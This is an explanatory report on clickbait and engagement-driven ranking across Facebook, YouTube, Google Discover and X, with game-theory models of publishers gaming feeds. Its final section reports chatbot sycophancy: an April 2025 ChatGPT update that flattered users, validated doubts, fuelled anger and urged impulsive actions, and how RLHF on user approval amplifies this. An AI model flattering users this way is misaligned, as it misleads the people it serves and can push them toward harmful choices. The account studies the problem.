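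A Facebook memo from November 2018, described by Metz, found that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments on them were more negative. A check of 13 other popular publishers and domains showed that the problem went well beyond BuzzFeed. The memo predicted that some publishers would "do the right thing" while others pursued profit at their audience's expense. Publishers could see the pattern too. A 2019 report described by Nieman Lab found that Facebook's feed change had pushed up articles on abortion, religion and guns, and that the angry reaction dominated many Pages. Fox News drew nearly twice as many angry reactions as any other publisher.

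Facebook itself had encouraged some disagreement. In *Advice from Facebook for reaching wider audiences after the latest newsfeed updates*, a company representative told journalists that news on Facebook should be "a place where people can disagree, creating robust conversations". According to the same advice, asking for comments could get a post demoted. A publisher could follow both instructions by posting something that people would argue about without being asked to comment.

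Facebook's spokesman Andy Stone told the Journal that a ranking change was not "the source of the world's divisions", and that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades. He may be right, but Peretti's narrower complaint was about which posts the ranking rewarded, and Facebook's own researchers had found much the same thing. Lars Backstrom, by then a vice president of engineering, conceded that people would exploit any optimisation in some way and said a team was working to limit this.

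### Evidence from outside Facebook

Studies of American news on Facebook broadly support the complaints. *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook* (Fraxanet, Germano and colleagues, 2024) examined 1,231 popular news domains from 2017 to 2020. Engagement fell through 2017 and began to rise in early 2018. The share of clicks going to low-quality sources dropped suddenly in March 2018, then increased again. Sites outside the news sample also gained engagement, so publishers' tactics can't explain the whole rise, and the researchers don't claim that Facebook's ranking caused it.

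In *Quantifying Echo Chambers and Their Impact on News Engagement*, Shaw compared engagement with 35 large outlets in the year before the change and the year after. Outlets that Americans rated as more reliable in a 2017 survey lost about a fifth of their engagement, while less reliable ones gained about a fifth. But three outlets with very low ratings lost engagement, probably because Facebook had begun to favour trusted sources at the same time. Divisive articles also gained engagement, though a language model and a program trained on its ratings decided which articles counted as divisive. Shaw chose the cutoff between more and less reliable outlets to fit the results, and it fell at about USA Today's rating, so the less reliable group includes some ordinary newspapers.

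A third study, *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (Zaman, Couto and Garimella, 2026), collected posts from a sample of the Pages and groups that 1,115 Americans followed. In the year after the change, the political share of these posts was 15.5% higher than the earlier trend predicted, but the number of political posts barely changed. Political posts averaged 18% of the total over the whole decade studied. If their share was also 18% before the change, the number of non-political posts must have fallen by about a sixth.

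In Zaman and colleagues' data, Pages seem to have posted less about non-political subjects. They conclude instead that Facebook filtered those posts out, but the data include posts whether or not Facebook showed them to anyone. Some publishers may have shifted towards politics, while others posted less or gave up. The 2018 congressional elections may also have affected the mix of subjects.

### Who lost traffic

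Some publishers lost too much traffic to adapt. LittleThings, which offered feel-good stories and practical advice for women, closed in February 2018 after its unpaid Facebook traffic fell by 75%. Slate reported that its own Facebook traffic had fallen by more than 80% in a year, though the decline had begun in January 2017.

Chiou and Tucker, however, found no measurable effect of the January change on their 136 sites. They estimated a fall of 4%, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 19% to a rise of about 14%. The estimate covered only February and March, and large gains and losses can also cancel out in an average. Gruen and Townes compared the three months before the change with the three months after it at eight nonprofit news organisations. The number of users arriving from Facebook fell at five, by up to 33%, and rose at three, by up to 54%. The largest gain was at a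 site whose specialist subject had suddenly become national news.

### Changing the weights again

Facebook's staff proposed several ways to reduce the reward for outrage. One was to remove a boost for posts that people were likely to comment on or share further down a chain of reshares. Facebook made that change for civic and health information in the spring of 2020. According to an internal memo, Zuckerberg was open to testing it more widely but didn't want to launch it if it significantly reduced meaningful social interactions, the measure Facebook had introduced to improve the feed.

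Facebook cut the value of the angry reaction from 5 points to 1.5, and then to zero in a change planned for the autumn of 2020. It also planned to stop counting deleted comments and single-character comments, but longer comments still counted, even angry ones.

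## 2018–2026: clickbait after Facebook turned away from news

In February 2021 Facebook announced that it would test a feed with less news and political content, and by July 2022 it had applied the change worldwide. The change affected news in general, including posts with plain, accurate headlines.

*Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (Talaga, Wertz and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much visibility publishers lost. The researchers collected 5.2 million posts by 40 national US news organisations, from January 2016 to February 2025, and the 7.9 billion reactions (likes and similar responses) to them. They used reactions as a stand-in for views because they had no access to Facebook's data on who saw each post.

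A statistical program searched for dates when the pattern of reactions changed, and found 11. The researchers estimated the average number of reactions to a news post in each interval between those dates. The table shows most of the intervals since 2020.

| Period | Reactions per news post | Events around that time |
|---|---|---|
| April 2020 to March 2021 | 2,397 | Pandemic, presidential election |
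| July 2021 to April 2022 | 1,793 | Facebook expands its tests |
| April to October 2022 | 1,185 | The reduction reaches all users |
| October 2022 to June 2023 | 845 | Facebook reduces news further |
| June 2023 to April 2024 | 520 | Facebook blocks news in Canada |
| April to December 2024 | 633 | Presidential election |
| December 2024 to February 2025 | 1,193 | Facebook ends the reduction |

Reactions fell by 78% from the first of these periods to the lowest. They were unusually high in the first period, though, because reactions rise around presidential elections. Compared with the average of 1,551 in the two years before that period, they fell by about two thirds.

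Publishers hadn't cut back on posting, so a shortage of news can't explain the fall. Facebook users were also still reacting to other posts. Talaga's team followed 21 non-news Pages, such as those of Walmart, Netflix and the National Football League, and reactions to their posts rose by 78%. Relative to these Pages, reactions to news fell by about 88% (0.22 / 1.78 ≈ 0.12), though the comparison starts during the pandemic, an unusual time for sports leagues and restaurants. But the two sharpest drops, in spring 2022 and summer 2023, happened close to changes that Facebook had announced, and the non-news Pages had no such drops.

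Low-quality outlets, as rated by fact-checkers and similar organisations, lost the most. They averaged 2,924 reactions per post over the whole study, compared with 915 for high-quality outlets, and their lead was clearest around elections. During the reduction, all the outlets fell to about the same low level.

Facebook's parent company, Meta, announced the end of the policy on January 7, 2025. Reactions to news almost doubled, to about half their 2020–21 level, but only low- and medium-quality outlets gained. The data end five weeks after the announcement and cover the turbulent start of Donald Trump's second term, so the recovery may since have faded or changed. The program's best estimate for the start of the rise was December 9, 2024, before the announcement, although its margin of error includes January 7.

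### Whether the clickbait updates had a lasting effect

Because Facebook cut back on news, it is hard to credit its clickbait updates of 2014 to 2017 with any lasting decline in clickbait. Suppose someone saw 100 news posts a week in 2020, 10 of them clickbait. If Facebook then showed them 78% fewer news posts of every kind, they would see 22, about two of them clickbait. Clickbait would have fallen by 78% even if the headline classifiers had become no better at finding it. To credit the classifiers, a researcher would need to know that clickbait's share of news posts fell by more than it would have without them.

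The losses of low-quality outlets seem to be due more to the reduction in news than to the earlier clickbait penalties, even though such outlets probably use more clickbait. The gap between high- and low-quality outlets closed during the reduction and began to reopen when Meta ended it. This evidence isn't conclusive, because Meta relaxed its content moderation at the same time and a low-quality article can have a plain headline.

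Talaga's team matched the 11 dates to events including elections, the January 2018 change and the later reductions in news, but not to any clickbait update. This is weak evidence that the updates had little effect, since penalizing some posts can give others more room in the feed and leave the average unchanged.

News headlines have moved towards clickbait. *The evolution of online news headlines* (Nickl, Moussaïd and Lorenz-Spreen, 2025) tracked about 40 million headlines from English-language outlets over two decades. *Journalism*, the Max Planck Society's summary of the research, reports that headlines became longer and more negative, and used more pronouns and question words. Full sentences became more common than noun phrases like "Earthquake in Myanmar". On most measures, headlines at both high- and low-quality outlets became more similar to Upworthy's.

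If Facebook's penalties had permanently changed how publishers write, at least some of these features would probably have become rarer. But none of them is clickbait by itself. A longer headline can give readers more information, and an informative headline can be a full sentence, such as "Council Votes to Close Elm Street and Harbour Libraries". No one knows how headlines would have changed without the penalties, either.

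By 2025 publishers had less reason to write for Facebook. Links to the 20 websites viewed most in the feed made up only about 0.4% of everything people saw there in the second quarter, down from 0.6% in the first, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025).

### YouTube

YouTube explains its 2012 switch from clicks to watch time with the example of someone looking for footage of a Wimbledon match. The titles and thumbnails promise the match, but video after video shows a fan in a bedroom talking about it. When YouTube began to count watch time, views immediately fell by 20%. The fall is consistent with fewer people landing on the wrong video, but doesn't by itself prove that they were happier with what they watched instead.

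Watch time was also a flawed measure, since people sometimes stay up late watching videos and regret it. YouTube changed its recommendations in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction", according to a spokeswoman quoted in Fortune (2019). The company asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, and counts the time they spent as "valued watchtime" only if they give it four or five.

Most viewers never fill in a survey, so YouTube trained a model on the answers it gets and uses it to predict everyone else's. It checks the predictions against answers kept out of the training, but those also come from people who respond to surveys, so the model could still be wrong about people who never do.

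Click-through rate and watch time are still important in YouTube's system, alongside surveys, according to Search Engine Journal's account of an interview with the company's Todd Beaupré. A title that attracts clicks can therefore still help a video if viewers don't leave or rate it poorly.

For news and science, YouTube hires people to assess videos in addition to measuring viewer satisfaction, because some viewers are very satisfied with videos claiming that the Earth is flat. One of the assessors' questions is whether the content delivers on its promise. YouTube trains a model to imitate their judgments and promotes the videos that score well.

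YouTube also began to demote sensational tabloid videos in 2015. It reports that total watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months, compared with leaving the videos unrestricted. The gain is small and comes from the company's own data, but it is evidence that a feed can demote sensational material without losing viewers' attention.

In December 2024 YouTube announced a harsher penalty for "egregious clickbait" (YouTube, 2024). It would remove videos whose title or thumbnail promises something the video doesn't deliver, especially videos about breaking news or current events. One example was a title announcing that the president had resigned, on a video that never mentions a resignation. To give creators time to adjust, YouTube would at first remove videos without issuing a strike, a formal mark against the channel. YouTube started enforcement in India and promised in its policy log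 for January 2025 to add more countries over the next few months. In neither announcement did it give figures for removals or for its expected error rate.

The rule covers titles that promise something the video doesn't deliver, so it catches exaggeration more readily than withheld information. "You Won't Believe Who Just Resigned" would be acceptable if someone had resigned and the video said who. For titles that only withhold information, YouTube still relies on watch time and surveys to tell whether viewers felt cheated.

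### Google Discover, Facebook and X

On February 5, 2026, Google began updating Discover, its personalised feed of web articles. Google (2026) said the update would reduce "sensational content and clickbait" and show more local articles and more in-depth, original ones from sites with expertise in the subject. Google judges expertise topic by topic, so a local newspaper with a regular gardening section can count as an expert on gardening, while a film review site with one gardening article probably can't.

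Discover shows clickbait articles less, but Google didn't explain how it recognises them. The update took 21 days to roll out, according to Search Engine Land (2026), and at first covered only English-language users in the United States. The only result Google published, without numbers, was that people in its tests found Discover "more useful and worthwhile". Because Google made all these changes together, a publisher that lost traffic couldn't easily tell whether its headlines were the reason.

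Meta's newer measures on Facebook target spam, which only partly overlaps with clickbait. *Cracking Down on Spammy Content on Facebook* (2025) lists long, distracting captions, often with far too many hashtags, and captions unrelated to the post, such as facts about aeroplanes under a picture of a dog. Accounts that use such captions can't earn money from Facebook, and their posts are shown only to their own followers. Networks that post the same material from hundreds of accounts also lose their earnings, and Facebook may show their posts to fewer people. The vague library headline would not break any of these rules.

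Meta reported removing more than 100 million fake Pages in 2024, before it announced these measures. Tubefilter's *The fight against “unoriginal” content (including AI slop) is coming to Facebook* reports that Meta had also penalised 500,000 accounts for spammy behaviour since the start of 2025. These counts measure Meta's enforcement rather than how much spam people still saw, and a rise could mean either better detection or more spam.

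X, formerly Twitter, cut payments to all aggregators (accounts that repost other people's material) "to 60%" in one payment cycle and planned a further cut of 20% in the next. In remarks published by Social Media Today, Nikita Bier of X said that flooding the feed with stolen reposts and clickbait had crowded out "real creators". Bier also announced a permanent deduction for "habitual bait posters" who put "BREAKING" on every post.

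Unlike the other companies, X said it would not reduce the reach of these posts. Its penalty affects the second of the three conditions for exploiting a proxy, that gaming it is cheaper than improving quality, because clickbait now earns its author less. But the penalty doesn't deter publishers that use X to bring readers to their own websites and earn their money from advertising there. An account can also replace "BREAKING" with another word to avoid the penalty. Bier gave no figures on whether clickbait had declined.

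### What readers say, and what they click

Readers tend to tell researchers that they disapprove of clickbait. *The clickbait paradox* (Vijaykumar, PLOS ONE, November 2026) describes an online experiment in which 203 adults rated mock social media posts. Each post was either accurate or false, and either in a clickbait style or not. Participants reported how likely they were to like, comment on or share each post, and how truthful and credible it seemed.

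Participants said they were unlikely to interact with any of the posts, especially the clickbait ones. They also rated clickbait posts as less truthful and credible, and the ratings fell most when the post was accurate. A careful newspaper may therefore lose more trust by using a clickbait headline than a site that makes things up would. The difference could be partly because people already doubted the false posts, which left their ratings less room to fall.

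The drop in engagement was concentrated among people with greater news literacy, or knowledge of how news organisations work. Those with less were more likely to believe clickbait posts. Wasike (2026), in *SHOCKING! College professor reveals hidden secrets of news headlines. Can you guess?*, also found that people with higher news literacy engaged less with clickbait, in a study of 858 American social media users. Training people to spot clickbait also reduced their engagement with it. The training helped them recognise clickbait headlines but didn't improve their overall accuracy once ordinary headlines were included. They may have become more suspicious of honest headlines too.

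AdNews' *Trust in news is being eroded by clickbait headlines* (2026) describes an Australian study in which researchers asked 55 adults to record online content they found false, misleading or untrustworthy. Mainstream news outlets with clickbait-style headlines were among the sources they identified most often.

Yet sensational posts can do well in a live feed. *Analyzing Sensationalism in News on Twitter X* examined 25,600 tweets by news organisations and found that those with more sensational features got more likes. The study was observational, so the more sensational tweets may also have been about more exciting events. Still, the result is a reason not to rely on what people say about mock posts to predict what they will do.

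Vijaykumar's participants rated how likely they were to like, comment and share, but not how likely they were to click, which is what clickbait is meant to make people do. Wasike cites earlier research in which question headlines got more clicks than plain ones, although readers trusted them less and were less willing to comment on or share the stories. People can click on a headline to get the answer and still think badly of whoever wrote it.

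The setting also matters. People in an experiment read each post because they have been asked to, so they have time to notice that it is clickbait. They may also not want to admit to a researcher that they would fall for it. In a feed, they decide in a second or two, while they are still curious and the answer is one tap away. Wasike found, contrary to the study's hypothesis, that people with a stronger drive for information engaged more with clickbait.

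Even if everyone predicted their own behaviour perfectly, the average rating could fall while clicks rose. Suppose the 1,000 people shown each library headline also rate their interest from 1 to 7. For the clear headline, the 20 who click give it a 7 and the other 980 give it a 3, so the average is 3.08. For the vague headline, the 40 who click give it a 7 and the other 960, mildly irritated, give it a 2. The average drops to 2.20, while clicks double.

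## Formal models of publishers who can improve quality or game the ranking

After 2015 Upworthy paid for original reporting and still tested its headlines for clicks, so it could put effort into both quality and clicks in the same article. Immorlica and colleagues modeled publishers who divide their effort this way while competing for a place in a feed. The model is far simpler than Facebook, but it yields definite results about how publishers behave once they have all adjusted to the ranking.

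### The model

Each of P publishers (the paper calls them creators) makes one post and decides how much quality, q, and how many tricks, g, to put into it. Quality is effort that benefits the reader, such as checking facts. A trick wins engagement at the reader's expense, as a sensational headline does. The paper's main example uses three formulas:

- The post's measured engagement is q + g. The platform gives tricks as much credit as quality.
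- The post costs its publisher q + γg, where γ (gamma) is the cost of one unit of tricks. It is at least 0 and less than 1, so tricks are always cheaper than quality.
- The reader's benefit is q − g/t + α. Here t is the reader's tolerance for tricks, and α (alpha) is what a post is worth if nobody put any effort into it.

A benefit of zero means the reader would be just as happy doing something else, and readers ignore any post with a negative benefit. The platform therefore excludes those posts and shows the one with the highest engagement among the rest. The publisher of that post earns 1 and the others earn nothing, but all of them pay their costs.

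The paper looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of plans in which no publisher could do better by changing only its own.

### Two publishers and one kind of reader

In the simplest case, there are two publishers, t = 1 and α = 0. The reader tolerates one unit of tricks for each unit of quality. Tricks cost less than quality as a way to get engagement, so a publisher uses as many as the reader will tolerate, and g = q. If γ = 0.5, a post of quality q costs 1.5q.

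The publishers can't settle on a fixed level of quality. If both choose 0.2, each pays 0.3, wins half the time and makes an average profit of 0.2. But either could raise its quality to 0.21, win every time and make almost 0.69. Its rival would then go higher, and this would continue until a post cost as much as the place in the feed was worth. One publisher would then do better to give up, and the other could lower its quality again.

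In equilibrium, each publisher instead picks its quality at random, with every level from 0 to 2/3 equally likely. A publisher that picks 0.4 beats its rival 60% of the time and pays 0.6, while one that picks 0.2 wins 30% of the time and pays 0.3. Every level in the range earns zero profit on average, so neither publisher has a reason to change. In a real feed, this randomness would correspond to a mix of posts ranging from careless to careful.

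The table gives the results for several costs of tricks, and for a platform that could somehow rank by quality alone.

| Ranking | Cost of tricks (γ) | Average quality of the post shown | Average benefit to the reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| By engagement | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
| By engagement | 0.5 | 0.44 | 0 |
| By engagement | 0.9 | 0.35 | 0 |
| By quality | any | 0.67 | 0.67 |

### Quality and tricks rise together

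When the model has only one kind of reader, posts with more tricks have at least as much quality as posts with fewer, because a publisher that adds tricks must also add quality or the reader will ignore the post. Publishers in the model therefore don't split into some that specialise in good articles and others that specialise in tricks.

The post with the most engagement is therefore also the best one available. Ranking by engagement harms the reader only through the tricks in that post, which cancel out the value of its quality.

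*Game Theoretic Analysis of Clickbait or Fake News and Real News* (2020) reaches a similar result with a different model, in which news organisations serve both gullible readers and readers who want only real news. An organisation with a bigger budget produces more real news and also more clickbait or fake news.

Immorlica and colleagues tested their prediction using a survey in which 1,730 Twitter users answered questions about the top ten tweets in their personalised and chronological feeds. They used the apparent anger of each tweet's author, rated from 0 to 4, as a measure of tricks and the number of likes as a measure of quality. Angrier tweets did tend to have more likes, but the correlation was only 0.13 in the personalised feed and 0.09 in the chronological one. For non-political tweets, the correlations were 0.05 and practically zero, respectively.

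Even a strong correlation would have been hard to interpret. Likes are a form of engagement, and the model assumes that tricks raise engagement by themselves, so angry tweets could get more likes without being better. Well-known accounts also get more likes whatever they post.

### Why costlier tricks can lower quality

The table shows average quality falling from 0.67 to 0.35 as tricks become more expensive. A publisher never spends more than 1, the value of winning. It keeps using tricks as long as they are cheaper than quality, so when their cost rises, it has less left to spend on the article.

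Immorlica and colleagues conclude that platforms may improve quality by publishing their ranking formulas, as Twitter did in 2023, because publishers then waste less effort working out how to game them. But higher quality doesn't always make readers better off. If α is 0.5 instead of 0, the reader's average benefit is 0 when tricks take no effort, about 0.01 when γ is 0.5 and about 0.03 when γ is 0.9. Making tricks easier would therefore leave readers very slightly worse off, even though it would raise the average quality of what they read.

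The paper also excludes values of γ above 1. By the same arithmetic, if tricks cost more than quality, publishers would stop using them, average quality would jump back to 0.67, and the reader would get the full benefit. A modest increase in the cost of tricks can therefore lower quality, even though a large enough one would end the tricks and restore it.

Demotion has a similar threshold. Suppose the platform can recognise tricks and gives them only partial credit. In the two-publisher case with γ at 0.5, cutting the credit by a third changes nothing, because it lowers both publishers' scores in the same proportion and winning with tricks still takes less effort than winning with quality. If the platform cuts the credit by more than half, quality takes less effort per unit of engagement, and publishers stop using tricks. Real demotions are less clear-cut, since headline classifiers make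 mistakes.

Gaming the ranking has probably become easier for publishers. *News Consumption in the Digital Age* (Capozza, Haaland and colleagues, 2026) describes how the move online let news outlets collect richer data on individual readers, which makes it easier to find out what they will click. Under the model, this should have raised the average quality of what people read, but nothing in Facebook's history suggests that it did.

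### Comparing engagement with chance

With one kind of reader and a positive α, ranking by engagement serves the reader worse than showing a post at random. If the platform chooses at random, publishers have no reason to make an effort, so every post is worth α. With α and γ both at 0.5, the reader gets 0.5 from random posts and about 0.01 from the feed ranked by engagement. Competition leads publishers to improve quality, but it also leads them to add tricks, and the harm from the tricks outweighs the added quality by almost 0.5.

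This result depends heavily on effortless posts being worth reading. A friend's holiday photo may be, but a news report that nobody worked on probably isn't. If α is zero or negative, the reader gets nothing on average from either method. In another version of the model, which deals with watch time and has two kinds of viewer, ranking by engagement does better than chance in some cases and worse in others.

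A platform that cares only about engagement may do better to rank posts by quality than by engagement if its readers differ widely in their tolerance for tricks. A publisher that uses tricks suited to the most tolerant readers drives the others away, but if it uses fewer, it loses the tolerant readers to a rival. With ten sufficiently different kinds of reader, a publisher may expect to win only about a tenth of the audience, so it limits its effort. The paper constructs such a case, in which average quality is at most 0.1 under ranking by engagement, compared with 0.67 under ranking by quality. With enough kinds of reader, ranking by engagement also produces less total engagement than ranking by quality.

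YouTube's watch time rose slightly after it demoted tabloid videos, which is consistent with this. But YouTube measured the gain over a short period, so it may have come from viewers' preferences rather than any change in what publishers made.

### Where Facebook differs from the model

The model's assumption that a ranking shapes what publishers make is well supported. In 2016, Quartz's *Facebook can't kill clickbait* blamed Facebook for the listicles and annoying headlines it was trying to demote. Upworthy's later articles combined quality and tricks, as the model predicts. Nickl and colleagues' headline data also fit the model, since high- and low-quality outlets both moved towards Upworthy's style.

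Content farms are harder for the model to explain, because a post with many tricks and no quality would attract only very tolerant readers. Shaw also found that less reliable outlets gained engagement after Facebook's 2018 change while more reliable ones lost it. The best post always wins when the model has only one kind of reader. The model can account for Shaw's finding only by adding readers with a high tolerance for tricks, who may choose a poor post over a good one.

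Readers probably do differ in this way. Munger ran two experiments, one on people recruited through Facebook ads aimed at those who like clickbait and the other on paid online workers. Older people and non-Democrats preferred clickbait headlines more strongly than others did.

The most clearly false assumption is that readers know what a post is worth before they open it. Curiosity gaps work because readers don't know what the post contains. Immorlica and colleagues acknowledge this simplification and suggest a different interpretation for platforms that rank posts by clicks, in which people quit the platform if their benefit falls below zero. But someone who feels cheated by one article usually goes back to the feed. A publisher can therefore disappoint many readers before any leave, and most of the harm falls on Facebook and other publishers.

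The model also has a fixed ranking formula, which publishers understand. Facebook kept changing its formula, as Talaga and colleagues point out, and publishers such as Upworthy had to guess what it rewarded. A publisher in that position may put less money into any one trick and prefer tricks that produce results quickly, because the next update could make them worthless.

Finally, everybody in the model meets only once, so readers can't learn to avoid a publisher. The study of more than 2 million posts and tweets summarised by the Media Management and Transformation Centre suggests that real readers do learn, since outlets that used too much clickbait lost interactions. Munger's experiments found no evidence that reading clickbait headlines reduced trust in the media as a whole, but a reader can stop trusting one site and still trust others.

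### Threatening the publisher instead of the post

Kleine Buening, Saha and colleagues (2023), in *Bandits Meet Mechanism Design to Combat Clickbait in Online Recommendation*, model a platform that recommends the same publishers thousands of times and learns about them as it goes. Each publisher has a fixed value, v, which is what readers get on average after a click. It chooses its click rate, s, through the headlines it writes, and it wants as many clicks as possible. The platform wants clicks too, but it also wants headlines to match the articles. One formula for its payoff is

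sv − λ(s − v)²

where λ (lambda) sets how much a mismatch matters. If λ is 5, the platform's ideal click rate is 1.1 times v, so it actually prefers headlines that are slightly more attractive than the articles deserve.

Ranking by this payoff can fail to prevent clickbait even if the platform knows every publisher's value and click rate. For example, the best publisher might have a value of 0.8 and the runner-up 0.7. At its ideal click rate of 0.88, the best publisher gives the platform a payoff of 0.67. If it exaggerates until everybody clicks, the payoff drops to 0.60. The runner-up can offer at most 0.51, however honest its headlines are. The platform therefore keeps recommending the best publisher, which has no reason to tone down its headlines.

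Kleine Buening and colleagues' solution is to threaten publishers with permanent removal if their click rates clearly differ from the ideal for their value. The difference required for removal shrinks as the algorithm gathers more evidence. In a run of 50,000 recommendations, its margin of error for a publisher's click rate is about 0.47 after it has recommended that publisher 100 times, and 0.05 after 10,000 times. An honest publisher is very unlikely to be removed through bad luck.

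The threat works best on the best publishers, because they expect the most recommendations and so have the most to lose. In a simulation, four publishers with values from 0.675 to 0.75 started with the most exaggerated headlines possible and adjusted them over 20 runs. The best publisher ended up close to the platform's ideal, and the others exaggerated more the lower their value was. With an ordinary learning algorithm that made no threat, all four kept exaggerating almost as much as they could. The platform did worse in the early runs, when it dropped publishers so readily that it often had to choose at random.

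This kind of threat can succeed when a penalty on single posts fails. Suppose an honest post earns its publisher 1, and a clickbait post earns 2 if the filter misses it and 0 if it is caught. If the filter catches 40% of clickbait, a clickbait post earns 1.2 on average and is still worth posting. But if each catch also costs the publisher the earnings from its next 50 honest posts, the expected loss is 0.4 × 50, or 20, far more than the 0.2 gained by posting clickbait instead of an honest post. Even a filter that caught only one clickbait post in 25 would deter this publisher.

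Such a severe penalty requires more than one piece of evidence. A filter that wrongly flags 2% of honest posts has a 64% chance of flagging a completely honest publisher at least once in 50 posts. In 2016 Facebook penalized Pages and domains only after a consistent pattern, but the penalty was temporary and therefore a weaker threat than permanent removal. Facebook has never published data showing whether this penalty on publishers worked better than its later one on posts.

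### Publishers with little to lose

Threatening a publisher with future losses works only if it expects to stay in business. Munger (2019) argues in *All the News That's Fit to Click* that social media made it profitable to run news sites that don't expect to last. His theory draws on the economist William Baumol's idea of a contestable market, in which newcomers can enter quickly, use the same technology as established firms, and leave without losing their investment. This encourages "hit-and-run" competition, in which a firm enters, takes a quick profit and leaves.

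A newspaper's reputation used to prevent this. It took years of expensive reporting to build and was worth nothing if the paper closed, so newcomers couldn't easily match it and the paper had good reason to protect it. On Facebook, a link to an unknown site has a headline, a photo and a caption, just like a link to The New York Times. Readers also see which friends have shared or liked it, which can replace the publisher's reputation as a reason to believe the story.

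Munger calls the result a credibility cascade. The first people to share a false story are those least willing or able to check it. Their shares make it look more credible to slightly more careful readers, who then share it too. Sometimes established news outlets end up reporting it. Munger cites Jestin Coler as a publisher who benefited. From 2013, Coler set up at least twenty sites staffed by anonymous freelancers. One of them, the Denver Guardian, published an invented story about an FBI agent's death during the 2016 election. The article presents a theory and no new data, so it doesn't establish how often such cascades happen.

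In the earlier calculation, a site like this could respond to a penalty by reopening under another name. If that costs a tenth of what an honest post earns, the expected loss from posting clickbait is 0.4 × 0.1, or 0.04, which is less than the gain of 0.2. A penalty that would deter an established newspaper would hardly matter to Coler, though it could still limit how many people each site reached before its owner replaced it. A platform could also give new sites little reach until they had a record, but this would hurt honest newcomers too.

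### Readers who can choose to be selective

Readers can also reward good publishers without the platform's help, if they find it worth the trouble. In *An attention economy model of co-evolution between content quality and audience selectivity* (Chujyo, Okada and colleagues, 2026), publishers choose between making good posts at a cost and poor ones for free. Readers choose between searching for good posts, which takes effort, and reading whatever comes along. Over time, each side copies the choices that bring the highest payoffs.

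Good posts can survive only if

m × σ × (1 − σ) × b > c

Here m is the number of posts, σ (sigma) is the share of them that a reader has time for, b is the extra benefit of a good post over a poor one, and c is the cost of being selective. If there are 20 posts, a reader has time for half of them, and b is 1, then the left side is 5. If c is 10, readers won't be selective, so publishers stop making good posts and the market is left with poor ones.

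In another of the paper's examples, b is 3 and c is 2, so the left side is 15 and the condition holds easily. The market then settles with about 93% of publishers making good posts and fewer than 4% of readers being selective. That small share of readers is enough because they give all their views to good posts, and a good post costs only as much as two extra views bring in. But a market that starts with almost no good posts and almost no selective readers stays collapsed even under these conditions.

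The condition doesn't include what publishers earn per view, so higher earnings won't save good posts if readers can't tell them from bad ones easily enough. Better labels, better search or a browser extension that summarises the article behind a headline could help by lowering c. Chujyo and colleagues tentatively suggest that generative AI may raise c by giving readers more material to sort through.

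*After One-Click Video* (2026) examines how a flood of new videos could affect a platform that tests each one on a small audience and promotes those that score well. In its toy model, if new content triples and all the additional videos are made to just pass the trial, good content falls to about 7% of the most widely promoted pool. Each trial also becomes less informative, because the score tracks quality less closely when makers aim for it.

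The platform may not want to filter out everything bad, either. *The Evolution of Trust under Institutional Moral Hazard* (2025) models an online marketplace that profits from sales and runs the ratings buyers rely on. The marketplace can profit from somewhat inaccurate ratings, but if they become too inaccurate, good sellers dwindle and buyers eventually lose trust altogether. The model leaves out sellers who manipulate their ratings and buyers who return to the same seller. A news feed that earns money from advertising has a comparable conflict of interest, since it can profit from clickbait as long as readers keep coming back.

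## 2025–2026: chatbots trained on user approval and the problem of flattery

A chatbot company can use its users' reactions to train the model that writes the replies, whereas publishers write for a ranking that somebody else controls. Researchers use the term sycophancy for a chatbot's tendency to agree with or praise the user beyond what is accurate or useful. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that flattered people so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI traced the problem partly to training on users' reactions.

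### How approval becomes a reward

A chatbot's model first learns to predict text, then learns from examples of good answers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) outlines the last stage, reinforcement learning. The model writes several responses to a prompt, reward signals are used to rate them, and training makes the higher-rated responses more likely.

People can't rate every response during training, so companies usually train a second program, a reward model, to predict their ratings. Often the data consists of comparisons, in which someone saw two replies and chose one. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, set out the mathematics. The reward model gives each reply a score, r, chosen so that this formula matches people's choices as closely as possible:

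Probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If people choose a flattering reply over a frank one 60% of the time, the flattering reply's score is higher by the natural logarithm of 0.6/0.4, or about 0.41. A thumbs-up rates a single reply instead of comparing two. A company can train a program to predict thumbs-ups, or use a method that directly makes replies with a thumbs-up more likely.

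Reinforcement learning then raises the average score while limiting how far the model moves from its original behaviour. In the ideal case, it multiplies the original probability of each reply by e^(βr), where r is the reply's score, and rescales the results to add up to 1. The optimisation pressure, β (beta), is how hard the training pushes towards high scores.

Suppose 20% of the original model's replies were flattering, all flattering replies have the same score, and all frank ones score 0.41 lower. Each unit of pressure then multiplies the odds of flattery by 1.5.

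| Optimisation pressure (β) | Flattering replies |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 1 | 27% |
| 5 | 65% |
| 10 | 94% |

Training can therefore turn a modest preference among raters into a model that flatters almost constantly, even though 40% of them chose the frank reply. Real training only approximates this formula, and real scores vary within each group.

The result also depends on the original model. If it almost never agrees with a particular false belief, training has little to amplify. But when training pushes hard for high scores, a few flattering replies with extremely high scores can dominate, even if flattering replies score lower on average. In computational experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that rewards often favoured agreement, and that this changed the models' behaviour in every configuration they tried.

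### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including better use of memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

Reward signals have weights, like the predictions in a feed's score, so adding a signal can change which reply scores highest. Suppose the primary signal gives a frank reply 0.7 and a flattering one 0.5, while user ratings give them 0.5 and 0.8. The flattering reply gets the higher total once user ratings make up more than 40% of the weight. OpenAI didn't publish its real weights.

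The update generally did well in offline tests, which run a model on prepared questions, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on the release specifically measured sycophancy, and the company decided that the users' approval outweighed the testers' doubts.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday, April 24, and completed it the next day. Users quickly complained. One asked mockingly whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT answered that it "has potential". The company said the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. On Sunday night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

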